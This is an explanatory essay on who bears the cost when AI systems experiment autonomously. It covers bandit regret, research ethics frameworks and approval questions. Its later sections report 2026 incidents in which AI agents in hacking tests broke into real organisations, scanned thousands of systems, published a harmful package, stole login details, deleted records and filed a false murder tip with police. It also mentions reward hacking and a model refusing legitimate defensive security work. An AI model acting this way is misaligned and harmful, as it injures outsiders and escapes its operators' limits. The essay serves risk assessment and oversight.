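# Risks of autonomous experimentation by AI systems and who bears the cost of trial and error

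## What autonomous experimentation is and whom it can hurt

In autonomous experimentation, an AI system chooses its own trials, carries them out and uses the results to choose the next ones. This happens in four main settings. Online services test headlines, prices and rankings on their users. In self-driving laboratories, software selects, performs and interprets physical experiments in a loop. Car companies gather data on public roads, from test vehicles and customers' own cars, to improve their driving software. Software agents, which use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, try one command after another until something works. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that one such agent broke into the AI hub Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

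Any of these trials can go badly for someone, and often that person or organisation had no interest in the answer.

### The experimental loop

The systems are built quite differently but follow the same cycle. Each starts with a guess about what will work, chooses a trial, runs it, observes the outcome, updates the guess and begins again. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) described a version that Microsoft ran on the MSN homepage for tens of millions of readers. The guess was a statistical model of which article a given reader would click. On 33% of visits, the software picked an article at random from the tens that editors had selected, and on the rest it showed the one the model rated highest. It allowed ten minutes for a click, fed the result back into the model, and deployed an updated model every five minutes.

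The guess can also be a scientific hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast genetics. Adam stored several competing hypotheses in logical form, each with a probability. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probabilities based on the results.

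In an ordinary experiment, people write a protocol that states what they will compare, on how many subjects and until when, and somebody else can read it before anything happens. The usual form online is the A/B test, which shows version A to one random group of users and version B to another. Nobody could have written such a protocol for MSN, because each trial depended on clicks from a few minutes earlier. People did decide the menu of articles, the 33% and the use of clicks as the measure of success, and those are what a reviewer could have inspected in advance. The loop also makes far more comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion ways of matching articles to readers takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests. The loop has no natural end either, because readers' tastes shift with the news and a system that stops exploring goes out of date.

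Much of what companies now describe as AI-run experimentation leaves more of the decisions to people. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meta that retrieves, checks and diagnoses experiment results, while the experimenters decide what to launch. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that invent changes to a recommendation system and test them on stored data, while people control the final review and the live experiment. The changes raised search volume by 0.23% once real users saw them. These agents do experiment autonomously, but no user is exposed to a change until a person agrees.

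Other systems reach users sooner. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent writes recommendation strategies, and each round of trials runs on 10% of real production traffic. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes an agent that continuously tunes the ranking of live shopping listings by searching for a setting, deploying it, observing sales and recalibrating. Its six online metrics are merchandise value, orders, advertising revenue, advertisers' return, clicks on ordinary listings and clicks on advertisements. None of these measures how good a deal the shopper gets, so selling someone a worse product at a higher price would count as a success.

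Autonomous experimentation also differs from plain error in that an exploring system sometimes takes an action that looks worse on present knowledge, because the result will be informative. A diagnostic program that gives a wrong answer is still choosing the answer that looks best from what it has learned, and a program that no longer learns can repeat the same mistake for years without running a trial. When a system explores, its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and decides what it may do, has allowed this in advance and has usually set how often it happens. Some of the resulting harm is therefore predictable in number, even when nobody can predict whom it will affect.

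### Exploration, exploitation and regret

The standard mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that picks one option from a fixed set in each round and sees only that option's result. Exploitation means picking the option that looks best on present knowledge, while exploration means picking an option partly to learn what it does. Some exploration is usually unavoidable, because an algorithm that always picks the first option never finds out whether the second is better.

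Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and its usual option fails 10% of the time. The system tries a randomly chosen alternative on 5% of users, or 50,000 people, and the alternative fails 12% of the time. The trial group then has about 6,000 failures instead of about 5,000. The trial shows that the alternative is worse, but about 1,000 more people have a bad outcome because of it.

That figure of 1,000 is the regret, the total outcome lost by not taking the best action from the start. Write μ* for the expected outcome of the best option and μ(t) for the expected outcome of the option that person t received. After T people,

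Regret(T) = [μ* − μ(1)] + [μ* − μ(2)] + … + [μ* − μ(T)]

In the example, 950,000 of these terms are zero and 50,000 of them are 0.02.

Refusing to explore can also produce regret. If the alternative had failed only 8% of the time, a service that never tried it would have had 20,000 avoidable failures among its million users. Designers therefore accept the smaller loss from exploring, and in many applications they are clearly right to do so.

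However, the sum is 1,000 whether the bad outcomes are scattered at random or fall on the same neighbourhood every time. It also doesn't show who the 1,000 are, because about one failure in six within the trial group is due to the trial and the other five would have happened anyway. Above all, it counts only the outcome that the operator chose to measure, so the regret does not change if a trial injures somebody whose outcome nobody recorded. On the MSN homepage, the measured outcome was a click, worth one if it came and zero if it did not.

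### Operators, subjects and third parties

Two groups besides the operator have a stake in a trial. A subject is a person on whom the system runs a trial. A third party, or bystander, is a person or organisation that is neither operator nor subject but that the trial can harm.

The people who bear the risks of an experiment can be different from those who benefit. *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a navigation service, which has no current data on a road's congestion if none of its users has driven there lately. The service therefore offers most drivers the best known route and occasionally sends one down a road where the traffic is uncertain. That driver is the subject of the experiment and may arrive late. The operator and later users get the traffic information. Residents of the road, who get the extra cars and may never have installed the app, are third parties.

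*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as an externality, meaning a loss that falls on someone other than whoever chose the action. Future users impose this loss on the current user, here the late driver, because the system passes over the option that looks best now only for the future users' sake. A regular user may recover the loss on later journeys, but the residents have no later journeys on which to recover theirs.

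An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, while the company was logging thousands of miles to develop its driving software. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) classes this as harm from exploration, because public testing puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk in order to collect data. The label is somewhat loose, since Uber's staff appear to have planned the driving, and the car was not choosing its own trials as the MSN software did. The case is still relevant here because the company wanted the data and its test driver had taken the job, but the woman crossing the road had no part in the arrangement.

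Injury is the gravest kind of cost and probably the easiest to see. Others are quieter:

- **Money.** Slivkins gives the example of a shop that offers each new customer a different price to learn what people will pay. Some customers pay more than they would have, and some leave without the product.
- **Clean-up work.** An organisation whose systems an agent has entered must find out what the agent touched, close the hole and replace any exposed passwords, whether or not the agent did lasting damage.
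- **Lost privacy.** Learning from a trial means recording it, along with facts about the subject. For logged-in MSN readers those included age, location and the topics they had clicked on before. Raji and Dobbe point to an older case, in which subscribers sued Netflix over private viewing records exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations.
- **False results.** King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and an opinion article in Newsday argues that claims of cheaper science often leave out the continuing expense of people to verify what the machines report. Much of that work can fall on other researchers, who had no say in how many results the system would produce.

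### Where the question came from

Concern for the people being experimented on is as old as the mathematics of the bandit problem. Slivkins traces the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson and to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were meant to yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Modern applications have mostly been on the web, where the subjects were readers and the worst outcome was usually that they saw a dull headline.

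People close to the technology raised the ethical question again in 2016. Microsoft's research project *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), which began that February, started from the complaint that there had been very little public or scientific debate about how such experiments affect individuals and communities. Bird, Barocas and three colleagues (2016), from the same circle, wrote the workshop paper *Exploring or Exploiting?*. Sarah Bird, the first author, also co-wrote the paper on the MSN system. Bird and colleagues accepted that large-scale experiments on users were nothing new, but worried that autonomous ones carried risks of their own, that companies were already trying them on a massive scale, and that the techniques were relevant to services people cannot easily do without, such as transport and healthcare.

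Bird and colleagues took their standard from medical research. They applied the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on research with human subjects, to autonomous systems. Respect for persons meant protecting users' autonomy, beneficence meant minimising the risk to users, and justice meant distributing risk fairly. In the example of the million users, respect for persons depends on whether the 50,000 had any say, beneficence on whether a smaller trial would have answered the question, and justice on whether the 1,000 bad outcomes keep falling on the same sort of people. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, has since raised the same concern about social media and generative AI, which it describes as constantly experimenting on people without institutional checks. The 2016 framework has a gap, because two of its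 three readings mention only users and leave out other people, such as pedestrians.

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including "safe exploration". Its running example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods do nothing to avoid such dangers. One picks an action at random some of the time, as the MSN software did. Another treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, might do even more harm, because a consistently bad plan can be worse than an isolated random mistake.

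Engineers could often avoid this by hard-coding which actions were forbidden, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. For a system that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure, and they sketched several more general remedies. Designers can score the system on its worst results as well as its average, or start it from expert demonstrations so that it needs to explore less. They can have it practise in simulation, or let it explore freely only where even its worst action is recoverable. They can also use a policy they already trust to block any action from which that policy could not recover. The system can ask a person before doing anything risky, although it may act too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

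These proposals assume that better design of the learning system can prevent harm. Raji and Dobbe object that real accidents have had other causes. Uber had a means of checking on its test drivers, but managers rarely used it, and federal investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause of the Tempe death. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the car but was not prepared to. An approver therefore has to look for more than a safe algorithm, though the algorithm still matters, because a manager who reviews every log cannot help if the system's first bad trial is fatal.

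Anyone who must approve, limit or judge such a system has several decisions to make, some of which must come before others. The first is whether to experiment at all, because stored data or a simulation may already provide the answer. If a live trial is still worthwhile, somebody has to identify the people outside it who could be harmed, measure the losses that exploration will cause, and decide how to divide them. Trials that could cause harm no later action or payment can undo have to be ruled out before anyone weighs average losses, and the remaining trials need limits that the system cannot cross while it learns. Automated laboratories also need a check on who may order which experiment. The next step is to get consent from the people affected and permission from whoever has authority over the place or system. The trial can then begin on a small scale, with monitoring and a stopping rule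 that the operator set beforehand. The last decision is who pays if harm still occurs, although an operator that knows this in advance may well choose its trials differently.

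## Deciding whether the system should experiment at all

An operator that wants to know whether something works can try it in the real world, look for the answer somewhere safer, or carry on without knowing. Carrying on also leads to a loss if the untried option is better, but that loss is harder to see because it won't appear in incident reports.

### An untested policy is also a gamble

The case for experimenting starts with the usual alternative, in which companies and governments pick something and impose it on everyone. *Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015) approvingly quotes the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris, who argue that this is also an experiment, run without consent and without knowledge of the consequences. Meyer calls the failure to see this the "A/B illusion", in which people notice the risk, uncertainty and imbalance of power when somebody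 compares A with B but ignore all three when somebody simply imposes A.

Pearson Education drew public criticism for randomly giving schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Apparently nobody had objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company relying on intuition instead of testing might well have given every school a worse version.

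Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a single decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a checklist that prevents deadly catheter infections. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, some that the director had it hung as a poster in every treatment room, and the rest that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. The badge scored 3.93 on average and the poster 4.35, but the experiment scored only 2.74. The pattern recurred in six of seven other areas, including the design of self-driving cars, where 11.5% and 19% of people objected to the two policies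 and 28% objected to an experiment comparing them. Healthcare workers reacted the same way as the public. The researchers also coded participants' written comments in four of the experiments. Of those who read about a trial, 18% complained that nobody had sought consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about an imposed policy, although the stories didn't mention consent in either case.

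These averages may mislead. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) imagine a choice between a dessert with dairy and one with peanuts, where 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Serving everyone the same dessert draws objections from 30%, while assigning the two at random draws objections from 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. It is better to compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like least. Since the original participants had each rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison by pairing people statistically. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the effect disappeared, with ratings of 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-liked option. They also thought the hospital story was unfair, because the director knowingly withheld a safety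 measure from some patients only in the experimental version.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered the statistical point by having 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower on average than each person's less-liked policy. The exception this time was the scenario about self-driving cars. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

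Later studies have not settled the matter. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Nina Mazar and two colleagues ran seven studies, adding countries and changing the wording, and found the aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the other six changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 28% and 57% of them, depending on the scenario, rated the trial below both of the options it compared. The aversion was weakest for new COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could think experts already knew the answer. It seems that many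 people react this way to some trials, and that the reaction depends heavily on the setting and on how the trial is described.

Officials may go ahead with a programme even when its effects are uncertain. Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out such a programme on a large scale than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it, according to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*.

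The argument that an untested rollout is a gamble doesn't depend on these surveys, but it does assume that A and B are both acceptable given what is known now, and that someone would otherwise have imposed one of them. An exploring system can violate both assumptions. It sometimes deliberately picks the option that looks worse, and if it writes its own options, it may try some that no manager would have given to everyone.

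Meyer also argues, in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that without experiments, policies rest on the intuitions of whoever happens to become a chief executive or head of a hospital. That is a good reason to test, but the chief executive still has the power to choose what counts as success. A company that tests thousands of prices to see which earns most has not given its customers any more say in what it charges.

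### What the knowledge is worth

Suppose the usual treatment for a disease cures 60% of patients. A new treatment cures either 40% or 75%, and doctors consider the two rates equally likely. Its expected cure rate is 57.5%, so a doctor with one patient to treat should use the old treatment. If nobody tests the new one, every later doctor should do the same.

Now suppose doctors try the new treatment on 100 people. That is enough to tell 40% from 75% with less than one chance in a thousand of getting it wrong. If the new treatment is worse, later patients get the old one and lose nothing. If it is better, doctors switch. For the 100 subjects and the next 10,000 patients, the expected effects are:

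Loss to the subjects = 100 × (0.60 − 0.575) = 2.5 cures

Gain to later patients = ½ × 10,000 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 750 cures

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and it comes entirely from the chance that the result will change what doctors do. If the new treatment cured either 40% or 55%, doctors would have no reason to switch whatever the result, and the trial would leave its subjects worse off without helping anyone. With the original figures, it takes 34 later patients for the expected gain to make up for the subjects' expected loss.

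The same example shows the danger of an untested rollout. Suppose the new treatment cures 85% in the good case instead of 75%. Its average is then 62.5%, above the old treatment's 60%, so a hospital that went by the average would give it to all 10,000 patients. If it actually cured 40%, there would be 2,000 fewer cures. A trial on 100 people would have shown this with only 20 fewer cures.

In the original example, the expected gain is 300 times the expected loss, but none of the gain goes to the subjects, who bear the loss. Each subject's chance of a cure drops from 60% to 57.5%, and the group ends up with either 20 fewer cures or 15 more. The trial is obviously right to someone who wants as many cures as possible, but the expected gain of 750 cures cannot justify it for someone who believes that doctors may not lower one patient's chances to help others unless the patient agrees.

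One way to reconcile them is to ask what people would choose before knowing which group they would be in. Across all 10,100 people, the trial raises the average chance of a cure from 60% to about 67%, so almost anyone would accept it. This is a fair argument for a service whose regular users take turns as subjects. It is much weaker for people the system selects repeatedly, and it doesn't apply to a bystander who will never use the service.

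The example also assumes that somebody knows the odds and that the worst outcome is a failed cure. Much of the case for restraint comes from situations where neither is true.

### The case for restraint

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Nature Communications later published as *Risks of AI Scientists*, argues that developers of scientific agents should put safeguards ahead of more powerful capabilities. It warns about malicious users, but also about harmless requests, because an agent with a legitimate goal may take a dangerous step to reach it or produce a hazardous by-product.

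Tang and colleagues identify risks in different parts of an agent. The language model can produce plausible falsehoods, and the planning component, which aims to finish the task, may miss long-term consequences. The agent may pick the wrong tool and set off a hazardous reaction, or design a compound without assessing its toxicity. It may also keep trying new approaches without recognising that none will work. This wastes money when the agent is only chatting, but each attempt in a laboratory is another physical trial.

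The paper's remedies include training and licensing users, auditing usage logs, and supervising how agents use tools. It illustrates what could go wrong but gives no accident rates, so an approver cannot use it to estimate how likely these problems are. Its criticisms of weak reasoning describe models from early 2024 and are now dated. Its criticism of poor feedback from the environment holds up better, because even an excellent reasoner cannot respond to a leak that no sensor detects.

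*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) opposes only systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight, a narrower position than its title may suggest. It distinguishes systems that develop their own objectives from those that pursue objectives people have set and those that also adapt to a changing environment. The MSN software from 2016 adapted all day, but its only objective was always clicks, so a rule against full autonomy would not have applied to it.

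Some of their twelve arguments also apply to systems the rule doesn't cover. One is about reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, and this can happen even when people set the objective. Another argument, based on the OECD's count of AI incidents in the media, is weaker. The count rose from below 100 to over 600 after February 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, when far more people started using AI and far more journalists started writing about it.

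The usual objection to human oversight is that it slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people from the work leaves them redundant and with less control over their own lives. That concern is serious, but it doesn't address the harm of delay to someone waiting for a cure. In the treatment example, a review that delayed the trial while 1,000 patients were treated would mean 75 fewer expected cures. Whether that is too many depends on what the reviewer is likely to catch. Review may catch very little in a comparison of two approved drugs, but it may prevent an explosion when an agent is mixing unfamiliar chemicals.

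It is also unclear what a reviewer should do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) cites a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper points out that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. A person who must approve 5,000 trials in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each.

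*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observed data and make forecasts but would not pursue goals in the world. It would give reasons that people or other AI systems could question. Such a system might make many trials unnecessary, but somebody would still have to decide whether to run an experiment when the existing data cannot answer a question.

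### Van de Poel's conditions at machine speed

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) sets out a fuller test of when such an experiment is acceptable in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows its effects on society, and by the time the effects are clear, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing new technology gradually and openly treating its introduction as an experiment. His test has sixteen conditions, which he adapted from three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule).

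He had in mind technologies such as automated vehicles and nuclear power, which people introduce over years. The right-hand column below extends his conditions to software that picks thousands of trials a day.

| Van de Poel's condition | With thousands of machine-chosen trials a day |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Workable for each kind of trial, but not for each trial |
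| 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with respect for privacy | Easy for outcomes the software logs; misses everyone else |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Stopping is quick, but slow harm may appear too late |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Works only through limits set in advance |
| 5. Conscious scaling up | Fails by default, since the loop expands whatever scores well |
| 6. Flexible set-up without lock-in | Mostly works, since the software keeps changing anyway |
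| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Hard to judge, because small trials can add up |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Applies to the system's objective, not to single trials |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Works, and matters more when no person chose the trial |
| 10. Informed subjects | Possible only as a general notice |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Possible for the system and its limits |
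| 12. Influence for subjects over the experiment | Possible when people set the objective, difficult afterwards |
| 13. Freedom for subjects to withdraw | Works for users who have an off switch, not for bystanders |
| 14. Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable subjects | Requires the system to recognise them, which may invade their privacy |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Software can track this across trials if its designers ask it to |
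| 16. Reversible harm or, if impossible, compensation | Needs a ban beforehand and somebody to pay afterwards |

Speed undermines the conditions on stopping and scaling up the most. The MSN software learned within minutes when readers disliked an article, but harm can take longer to appear. If a harm takes a week to show and the system runs 5,000 trials a day, another 35,000 trials will have started before anyone sees the first injury. By then the system may have assigned more trials to the harmful option, because it scored well on everything the software could measure quickly. Unless the operator capped that option's share beforehand, the system will have scaled it up without anyone deciding that it should.

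Most of the other conditions can still be used if the approver applies them to the whole system, that is, to its objective, possible actions and limits. Much then depends on the range of possible actions. The editors' list of articles gave a fair idea of the worst that the MSN software could show, but someone who approves whatever strategies an agent may write has no comparable list.

Van de Poel avoids asking whether the benefits of a new technology outweigh its risks, because nobody knows either well enough to compare them. He would therefore distrust the figures in the treatment example if they were applied to a novel system. He also rejects individual consent as the main test, partly because one person could veto something of great benefit to everyone else. His conditions are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and he insists that they are not a checklist. This flexibility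 is sensible, but it gives a determined operator room to argue for overriding any condition, so it matters a good deal who judges the argument.

### Learning some other way

Under Van de Poel's first condition, the operator must consider whether it could learn the answer without exposing anyone. Stored data are usually the easiest place to look. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, an AI system that forms hypotheses and checks them against existing data. It found that sign-up forms with a soft shadow in the centre of a web page were associated with conversion rates 3.8 times as high. A large consumer brand then tested this design on its website, showing it to half of the visitors. The new design brought 15,100 sign-ups, about 4.4 times the old design's 3,400. The test confirmed the direction of the earlier finding,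 and the system did not have to try its weaker ideas on anyone.

Stored data cannot show the effect of something nobody has done, and they mislead when the people who received an option differ from those who did not. If doctors gave a new drug mainly to their healthiest patients, the drug would look better than it is. Vogt and colleagues note that randomised experiments have repeatedly overturned the results of observational studies. Sometimes ordinary variation among users allows enough comparison that deliberate exploration adds little, but the operator has to show this for its own case.

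Simulation can expose a system to thousands of failures without hurting anyone, so it is the obvious choice for actions that would be dangerous in the real world. It fails when the simulator leaves out whatever causes the harm. Van de Poel expects this to be common with social effects, which often become clear only after people start using a technology.

Volunteers have agreed to take part, but their results may not apply to everyone else. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who dislike experiments volunteer less and drop out more, while those who remain may be unusually enthusiastic, so an effect that looks large among them can shrink or vanish in the wider population. This is a particular problem for trials of compulsory policies, because people who opted in reveal little about people who will have no choice. Volunteers also cannot consent for other people affected by the experiment,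 such as the residents of a street where a driver has volunteered to test a new route.

A live trial can fail to answer the question. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that many medical trials need a much longer follow-up than technology companies' A/B tests allow. A system that judges a change by this week's clicks will not learn how the change affects people over five years, however many users it includes in the trial. If no method can answer the question in time to affect the decision, the operator should choose the option it has most reason to trust.

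### Questions for the approver

Before going further, whoever approves the system should be able to answer these questions:

- What decision could the result change, and what result would change it? If there is none, the trial has no value to set against its risks.
- What will happen without the trial? If somebody will impose the option on everyone anyway, a small comparison may be the safer course.
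- What have stored data, simulations and volunteers already shown, and why is that not enough?
- Do the subjects expect to gain or lose by taking part, and how many of them will be around to benefit from the answer?
- What is the worst action the system could choose, including any that it invents for itself?
- Which harms would its records miss, and how many more trials would it run before a person noticed them?
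- Who chose the measure of success, and does it include anything that matters to the subjects?
- Who can stop the system, and would that person want to if it were making money?

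## Finding the people outside the trial who could be harmed

A trial with no human subjects can still harm people outside it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, an AI agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AI companies run such tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be. The tester provides the machine and invents the company in the scenario, so an approver who lists only the intended subjects would list nobody. Yet in 2026, agents in hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations, and an agent in another Anthropic test sent the police a false tip about a murder.

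### The 2026 incidents

In the Hugging Face case, agents running two OpenAI models broke in while looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins, all during tests that the company ran with an outside firm, Irregular. A mistaken setting had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

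Meta also used Irregular. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular, and TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* quotes Irregular saying the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed.

The false tip came from a different kind of test, in which Anthropic told a model to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page listed an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the form for witnesses. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since switched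 off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring works.

| Test | Who was affected | What they lost | Who noticed, and when | When the operator told them | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, some of its users, and account holders on four other services | Login details, four private code repositories, some private data, clean-up time | Hugging Face, which went public on 16 July; OpenAI's alerts came on 19 July | 20 July | Helped investigate, gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence, began notifying the other services |
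| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Login details, user data, some deleted records, control of some systems | Anthropic, on 24 July, up to three months later | Tried all three on 27 July and had reached two by 30 July; all knew by September | Helped with repairs |
| Anthropic, January | Unnamed outside parties | Control of some systems | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later | By September | Gave the records to an outside evaluator |
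| Meta, disclosed 5 August | One unnamed company | Reportedly, changes to its internal systems | Details to follow Meta's investigation | Details to follow | Began an investigation |
| Anthropic, 18 July | Philadelphia police | A false statement in their tip records | Anthropic, after 72 days | 7 October, after 81 days | Notified the police, briefed the White House, began changing its training |

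Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face caught its intruder but at first did not know whose it was. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

The two companies that Anthropic had reached by its July report had noticed nothing, so an operator that waits for complaints would never have heard from them. The police missed the tip because their website had marked it as spam. The filter probably saved detectives from wasting time on it, but it also meant that only Anthropic could discover what had happened. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and nine days of it came after Anthropic had found the tip.

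People outside the trial who notice harm also have to work out what happened and respond to it. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to establish what the agents had done. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models for its defence, but their safety restrictions made them refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open-source Chinese model. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them.

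### Tracing whom a trial can reach

The approver should start with what the system could do, including if its barriers failed, and then work out who each action would affect. The assigned task is a poor guide to who could be harmed, because most of the organisations in the table had nothing to do with it. A trial can affect outsiders in at least five ways.

The simplest way a test can harm an outsider is through a shared name. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Anthropic called this the most serious of the three incidents in its July report, and later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Testers can reduce this risk with little effort by looking up every invented company,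 web address, person and phone number before the test starts.

Networks are harder because no planner can name everyone on the internet. When another Anthropic model could not reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The list can only describe such people as a category, such as "any organisation with a system online". Even from a category that broad, the approver can see that the barrier around the test protects a very large number of strangers and needs checking accordingly.

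Harm can spread through public services to people the system did not target. In the third of Anthropic's July incidents, the model published a harmful package in a public software repository. During the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's login details and used them to enter more of its systems. The company was not the target, and the model had no information about it when it published the package. A list of the people exposed through a public service must therefore include those who download from it as well as those who run it.

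The police form was also a public service. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Each rule covered a type of action that someone had anticipated. Anyone who asked who reads submissions to this form would have thought of a detective, and then of the victim's family.

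An experiment in a physical space can put anyone who happens to be nearby at risk. A list of these people would include the pedestrian in Tempe, the residents of the road the navigation service experimented on, and people working in the rooms next to an automated laboratory. The list should cover times as well as places, since a road that is nearly empty at noon may be full of children when school ends.

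Finally, somebody may reuse the results after the trial is over. OpenAI's agents copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one, where strangers could have found them. They also took private files belonging to CyberGym, a set of exercises for measuring hacking ability. If the answers to such exercises spread, later scores become less useful to anyone who relies on them to judge whether a model is safe. If the false tip had passed the spam filter, a detective might have treated it as evidence against an innocent person.

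The approver can usually lengthen a first list by asking who depends on the people already on it. Hugging Face's exposure also exposed its users. The agents also used a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised. They entered four accounts on other services, using one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only reading the other two.

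The second question is who holds something that would help the system succeed. Hugging Face hosted material related to OpenAI's tests, which made it an obvious place to look for answers. There was also a warning in May, when agents in other OpenAI training runs used Hugging Face accounts that belonged to other people. OpenAI has found no evidence linking its agents' activity there in late May to the July break-in, but by July anyone listing who could be harmed should have included Hugging Face.

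The list will never be complete, but it is long enough when another name would not change any limit or precaution. Each entry should record what the party could lose, whether it would notice, and how to reach it quickly. Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the three organisations when it published its July report. For a broad category of people, the best contact may be whoever runs the service between them and the trial, such as the software library's security team, whose systems removed the harmful package automatically.

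The public may never see the full list of those affected. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October involved federal, state and local government websites. It adds that the company did not name the websites because some of those affected had asked it not to. Anthropic says it notified each agency, but people who use government websites cannot tell which ones were involved.

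### Why a rare event still finds victims

Anthropic found its first three incidents in six runs out of 141,006:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

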